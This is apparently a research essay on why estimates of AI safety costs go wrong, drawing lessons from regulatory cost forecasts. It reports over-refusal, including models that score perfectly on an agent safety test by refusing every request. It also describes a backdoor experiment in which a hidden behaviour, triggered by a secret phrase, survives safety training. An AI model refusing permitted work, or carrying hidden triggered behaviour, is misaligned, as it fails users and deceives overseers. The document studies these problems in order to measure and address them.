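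The court held that the SEC had not properly considered the rule's effect on efficiency, competition and capital formation, as the law requires. Companies had warned that boards would spend heavily to defeat shareholders' candidates. The SEC replied that boards might choose not to, but it gave no evidence and didn't estimate the cost, although figures from earlier contested elections were available. The court also faulted the SEC for relying on too little evidence that the rule would improve companies' performance. An agency therefore had to estimate a rule's costs where it could, or explain why it couldn't, and a company that disliked a rule could challenge the agency's economic analysis instead of the policy.

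The SEC did not appeal. In 2012 it issued new guidance that gave its economists a larger role in writing rules. This probably improved the analysis, but firms can sue over a rule whose costs the agency underestimated, while hardly anyone can sue if it drops a rule because it overestimated them. A cautious agency may therefore prefer to issue no rule, or to give a high estimate that nobody can call careless.

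The ruling rests on the particular laws that govern the SEC, and it doesn't require a dollar value for every benefit. In 2013 the same court upheld another financial regulator's rule even though the regulator had not put a number on the benefit of preventing future crises. The court reasoned that the law does not require agencies to measure what can't be measured.

Over the next decade, most large US companies themselves adopted an arrangement similar to the ballot rule under pressure from investors, usually with the same 3% and three-year thresholds. Shareholders have almost never used it, so it has led to neither the expensive election fights that companies had predicted nor much of the discipline that the SEC had hoped for.

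## Do the causes of past forecasting errors apply to AI safety?

Most of the causes of error in cost forecasts for regulations also apply to AI safety. They don't justify lowering all AI cost estimates, because some of them make estimates too low. Fraas and colleagues list six reasons earlier researchers gave for wrong forecasts, with the likely direction of each error. The table adapts their list to AI.

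| Cause of error | Effect on forecasts for regulations | Effect on AI safety estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation after adoption | Mostly too high | Too high for a fixed task, but new models and attacks can raise the cost again |
| Wrong baseline | Either way | Either way |
| Incomplete adoption | Total cost too high | Industry totals too high, no effect on tests of one model |
| Worst-case figures | Too high | Too high, mainly in estimates for rules |
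| Interested estimators | Either way | Either way, and harder to check |
| Costs left out | Mostly too low | Too low |

### Six causes of error

Innovation has already made one AI estimate obsolete, since the extra computing needed for Anthropic's filters fell from 23.7% to about 1% in a year. Some innovation is foreseeable. When the EPA limited arsenic in drinking water, its forecast left out an iron-based filter material that was still in pilot tests, and many water systems then used it. Someone estimating the cost of AI safety work could avoid this mistake by checking which methods are close to ready, though the EPA's reliance on cheap ethanol from grass shows the risk of counting on them.

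People keep finding new ways around AI safeguards, whereas the sulphur a scrubber removes stays the same. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed public data on small text classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. On the main task, training against a strong attack brought that attack's success rate below 10% for every model. After training against a weaker attack, the strong attack still succeeded at least 15% to 35% of the time. A cost estimate based on today's attacks can therefore be far too low once somebody invents a stronger attack.

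Fraas and colleagues found that a wrong baseline was the most common cause of error. For a rule on the pesticide methyl bromide, the EPA used the national average strawberry yield, although California's farms produced much more per acre. AI researchers can make a similar mistake when they compare a model's answers across languages. The model may give weaker answers in a less common language even without safety training, so they would wrongly attribute an existing gap to that training. Yoon and colleagues avoided this by comparing versions with and without the safety behaviour in the same language. AI baselines also go out of date. Once customers expect a safeguard, a developer would pay for it anyway, so the cost of choosing safety falls.

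Incomplete adoption lowered the total cost of several workplace rules. It can distort a cost forecast for a whole industry, but not a benchmark loss, which describes one trained model. Firms can avoid a cost without breaking the rule. The EPA expected railways to rebuild most of their existing long-distance locomotives to its 1998 emission standards within ten years. They rebuilt only 6%, possibly because they preferred to put off the work and accept higher running costs. If an AI rule covered only newly trained models, developers might keep upgrading old ones. The rule would then cost less than forecast, but it would also improve safety less than planned.

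Unlike regulators, researchers don't have to defend their figures in court, but they can still produce a worst-case estimate by accident if they use harsh training settings. The 30.91-point loss in the "Safety Tax" experiment is best treated as a worst case because the experiment used a high learning rate and a dataset of identical refusals.

In both fields, the people who make the estimates often have a stake in the results. Fraas and colleagues left regulators' motives out of their review because the studies had no data that could test them. Motives are even harder to test in AI, because a frontier developer often has the only copy of its model from before safety training. Outside researchers are limited to the data and models they can get. About half of the studies in the regulatory review cover power plants, because US agencies publish detailed data on each plant, and most estimates of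 the alignment tax come from small models that anyone can download.

Omitted costs are the best reason to expect that some estimates of AI safety costs are too low. Over-refusal is the best documented of these. Tice and colleagues also count the complexity of implementing a method as part of its tax, since developers are less likely to use a complex one, but no benchmark measures this. Estimates also often leave out testing. Canale counted only the computing used for corrective training, although evaluation took 45% to 71% of the chip time for models with at least 3 billion parameters. Including evaluation would have raised the cost for those models to roughly two to three and a half times the training figure, and including the work of finding the faults would have raised it further.

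### Where AI differs from pollution control

A power company saves money when scrubbers become cheaper, whatever its rivals pay. But a frontier developer competes on model quality, so a safeguard can become harder to adopt even as its effect on performance shrinks. Suppose a safeguard lowers a developer's score by 5 points on the tests that customers care about. If the developer leads by 10, it can adopt the safeguard and stay ahead. A year later, a better method lowers the score by only 2 points, but the lead has shrunk to 1, so adopting the safeguard would put the developer in second place.

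Huang and colleagues' ten-minute DirectRefusal training run cut the model's reasoning score by nearly half, but the computing would cost only about $5 at $4 per chip per hour. A method that adds up hours and wages, as California's did, would have missed the drop in reasoning performance.

Delay can also cost much more than the safety work itself. If a developer expects a new model to add $2 billion a year in revenue, a six-week delay like Anthropic's postpones about $230 million of it. A filter that adds 1% to a $1 billion annual bill for answering requests costs $10 million a year. Even a perfect estimate of the filter's running cost is of little use to a developer deciding whether to wait for the filter if it leaves out the delay.

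The most serious difference is that safety could become more expensive as models improve and, as Leike expected in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, outgrow current techniques. Canale's second experiment is an early attempt to measure how the cost changes with size. It took seven Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and counted the training needed to bring a fault below a fixed rate. Canale describes the computing cost as

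B = a·N^α

where N is the model's size, a is a constant and α is the rate of growth. If α is below 1, the cost grows more slowly than the model. For answers that favour things like seeking power or resisting correction, α was 0.48, so a model ten times larger needed about three times as much computing to correct. For false answers it was −0.05, so the cost barely changed. For sycophancy (agreeing with whatever view the user has stated), the result was too uncertain to classify.

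These results are mildly encouraging, but they are a poor basis for predicting the cost for frontier models. The growth rates rose with model size. At 72 billion parameters, Canale's exploratory estimates of these rates were 1.15 for false answers and 0.99 for risky ones, with wide margins of error. Canale also proves that if the total cost is a sum of costs growing at different rates in this way, a trend fitted to small models will underestimate the cost for large ones.

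For example, suppose that correcting common faults costs 9 units on a small model, and that this cost doubles each time the model becomes four times larger. Correcting a rare fault costs only 1 unit on the small model, but that cost grows eightfold at each step. The total is 10 units for the small model and 26 for the next size up. Someone who expects the same 2.6-fold growth for two more steps will forecast about 176 units. The actual total will be 584, because the rare fault will account for 512 of them.

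Developers may be unable to measure the cost of fixing some faults because they can't find them. Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase triggers, in five models. When the safety training included the phrase, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour from every model. Without the phrase, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of the five. The fault was artificial and the setup was restricted, but the result shows that the cost of correcting known faults can be a poor guide to the cost of making a model safe.

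Finally, many AI estimates are measurements rather than forecasts. The formula that Sun, Zhang and colleagues use compares two models that already exist, so its result is closer to an ex post estimate, and later innovation can't make it wrong. The result becomes a forecast, with the usual risks of error, when somebody applies it to a different model or to next year's product.

One exception is *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026), which proposes a score for predicting the loss before training. The score estimates how strongly safety and general ability conflict inside the model. The team sorted its training examples into four groups by this score, trained on each group separately, and found larger losses where the score was higher. The score could help a developer choose between datasets, but four groups from one dataset are too few to show that it can predict the loss in a new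 generation of models.

### Which error does more harm?

If a cost estimate is too high, a developer may turn down a worthwhile safety measure. If it is too low, the developer may adopt a measure and then drop it when the true cost becomes clear.

Suppose a safeguard costs $0.1 billion to set up and $0.2 billion a year to run, and prevents expected losses of $0.4 billion a year. A developer that expects the running cost to be $0.6 billion a year declines it and gives up a net $0.9 billion over five years. If the developer instead expects $0.2 billion a year and the true cost is $0.6 billion, it adopts the safeguard, notices the error after a year and drops the safeguard, having lost $0.3 billion. The overestimate costs more because it lasts all five years, while the developer corrects the underestimate after one.

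That comparison reverses if the developer does something it can't undo because it expects to have the safeguard. It might release a model's weights, which nobody can recall, or train a more dangerous model, assuming it can afford the protection. If the safeguard proves too expensive and the developer drops it, the danger remains. So when a cost estimate is uncertain, a developer should be willing to try a safeguard it can easily remove, but should plan for the top of the cost range before taking a risk that depends on the safeguard.

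Anthropic's pledge to hold back models whose safeguards were not ready is the closest public example of a developer adopting a measure and then dropping it. The company replaced the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

This suggests that the pledge had become more burdensome than Anthropic expected, but the company never published a forecast of that burden, so the size of any error is unknown. Anthropic (2026) said the new policy reinforced what had worked and improved the rest. Nine months later the company delayed pretraining, ABC News reported, so Anthropic was still willing to wait after dropping the pledge. Still, other people may have relied on the original promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*,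 policies like this one had served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

### What a reliable estimate needs

Estimators should state their baseline and explain why it suits the decision. Fraas and colleagues recommend that regulators take better account of existing rules and of technologies already on the way. For AI, that means recording which safeguards the developer would have used anyway and what its rivals already do.

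The estimate should also compare methods at equal levels of safety. Canale's definition of the alignment tax does this by measuring the capability lost when a model reaches a fixed safety target. The proposed protocol also limits over-refusal, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything. But the target is hard to choose. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, 11 of 22 models received the same perfect score on one test because they refused every request. A harder test might have separated them.

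Even a good target can affect the estimate of α. Larger models in Canale's experiment gave fewer false answers to begin with, so they needed less improvement to reach the 10% target. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own error rate, the estimate rose from 0.09 to 0.57. (The 0.09 differs from the earlier −0.05 because this check used a looser rule for when a model had reached the target.) Much of the larger models' apparent advantage therefore came from their lower initial error rates.

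Uncertainty ranges should cover assumptions as well as noise. Fraas and colleagues point out that the EPA often used a single energy price forecast even though official high and low scenarios were available. AI estimates need repeated training runs for the same reason. In Canale's first run at 72 billion parameters, sycophancy appeared much harder to correct at that size, but two more runs reached the target after 128 to 256 examples, about as many as the next smaller models needed.

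A developer also needs to know how much compute or money the safety work takes, including the effects of testing, over-refusal and delay where they matter. Benchmark points are still worth reporting, because converting them into money depends on how customers respond. Whoever publishes the figures should disclose who funded the work and whether they sell the model or invented the method. Disclosure helps readers judge which way the figures might be biased, though it doesn't remove the bias. People with different interests can then repeat the measurement to check for it.

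Finally, the developer should plan a review when it adopts the measure. Fraas and colleagues recommend that regulators specify in advance what they will measure, when, with what methods and against which comparison group, and then publish the data. They also suggest staggering start dates to create comparison groups. A developer could do this by introducing a filter for some customers a month before others. It should also schedule reviews of the measures it rejected, because otherwise it won't find out if it overestimated their cost.

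Canale's study is a good example of how to make such measurements. Canale registered the methods and decision rules before running the main analyses, published margins of error, listed departures from the plan and repeated two of the tests on another family of models. The main set of 67 training runs took only 68 chip-hours, so limited compute is a weak excuse for omitting these steps on small models.

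Canale's study is a less complete model for what to measure. The main experiment measured the effort needed to reach a target while allowing at most a 2-point loss on MMLU, but did not estimate the capability lost at that target. It set no limit on over-refusal because the questions offered only two answers. Canale also ran the replication on other models, so an independent replication is still needed.

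### The requirements applied to one estimate

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* is a useful test because it publishes enough detail for readers to check. Its main result is that DGR improved reasoning scores by 30.2 points over ordinary training. The table shows those scores beside the same models' safety scores.

| Dataset | Reasoning score, ordinary / DGR | Average safety score, ordinary / DGR | Harmful answers on BeaverTails, ordinary / DGR |
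|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 / 48.7 | 99.5 / 96.3 | 1.2% / 1.9% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 / 44.1 | 98.4 / 98.1 | 17.1% / 4.8% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 / 42.3 | 98.4 / 98.4 | 40.0% / 39.9% |

The 30.2 points come from the DirectRefusal row, where the two versions are not equally safe. On WildJailbreak, one of the three tests in the average safety score, unsafe answers rose from 1.2% with ordinary training to 8.8% with DGR. The 21.2-point improvement on R1-ACT is a more reliable comparison because the two versions score almost the same on both safety measures. But both did poorly on BeaverTails, giving harmful answers to about 40% of the prompts, which the 98.4 average does not show.

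The paper makes clear that the 9.1-point loss that remains with DGR on DirectRefusal is relative to the same model, s1.1-7B, before safety training. It also gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model that averaged 40.2. Even ordinary training on STAR-1 leaves a slightly higher average than that, 40.7, but a much lower score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning (11.0, compared with 57.4). A developer replacing the older model would need to see the MMLU-Pro score, because the average alone would suggest that the change caused no loss.

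The results are reported without margins of error. Treating the test questions as a random sample and the two models' answers as independent gives a 95% range of about 6 to 12 points for the 9.1-point average loss. The average loss is therefore probably real for these two models, but the loss on the GPQA science test is only 4 questions out of 198. The range doesn't include variation from retraining the model.

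The DGR paper reports the loss in benchmark points and doesn't convert it into extra compute or money. Its over-refusal results don't separate original from rewritten data, so a developer can't tell whether DGR reduces over-refusal. The paper lists the researchers' employers, including the technology company Didi, and the team had an interest in its method succeeding.

The most important missing evidence is an independent repeat. The DGR team repeated part of the "Safety Tax" experiment, but this was not fully independent because the team included Tiansheng Huang, the original study's first author. The R1-ACT comparison is strong enough for a developer to justify trying DGR on its own model, but the 9.1-point loss is too weak a reason to reject safety training, especially since training a small add-on instead of the whole model caused no average loss in the same paper.
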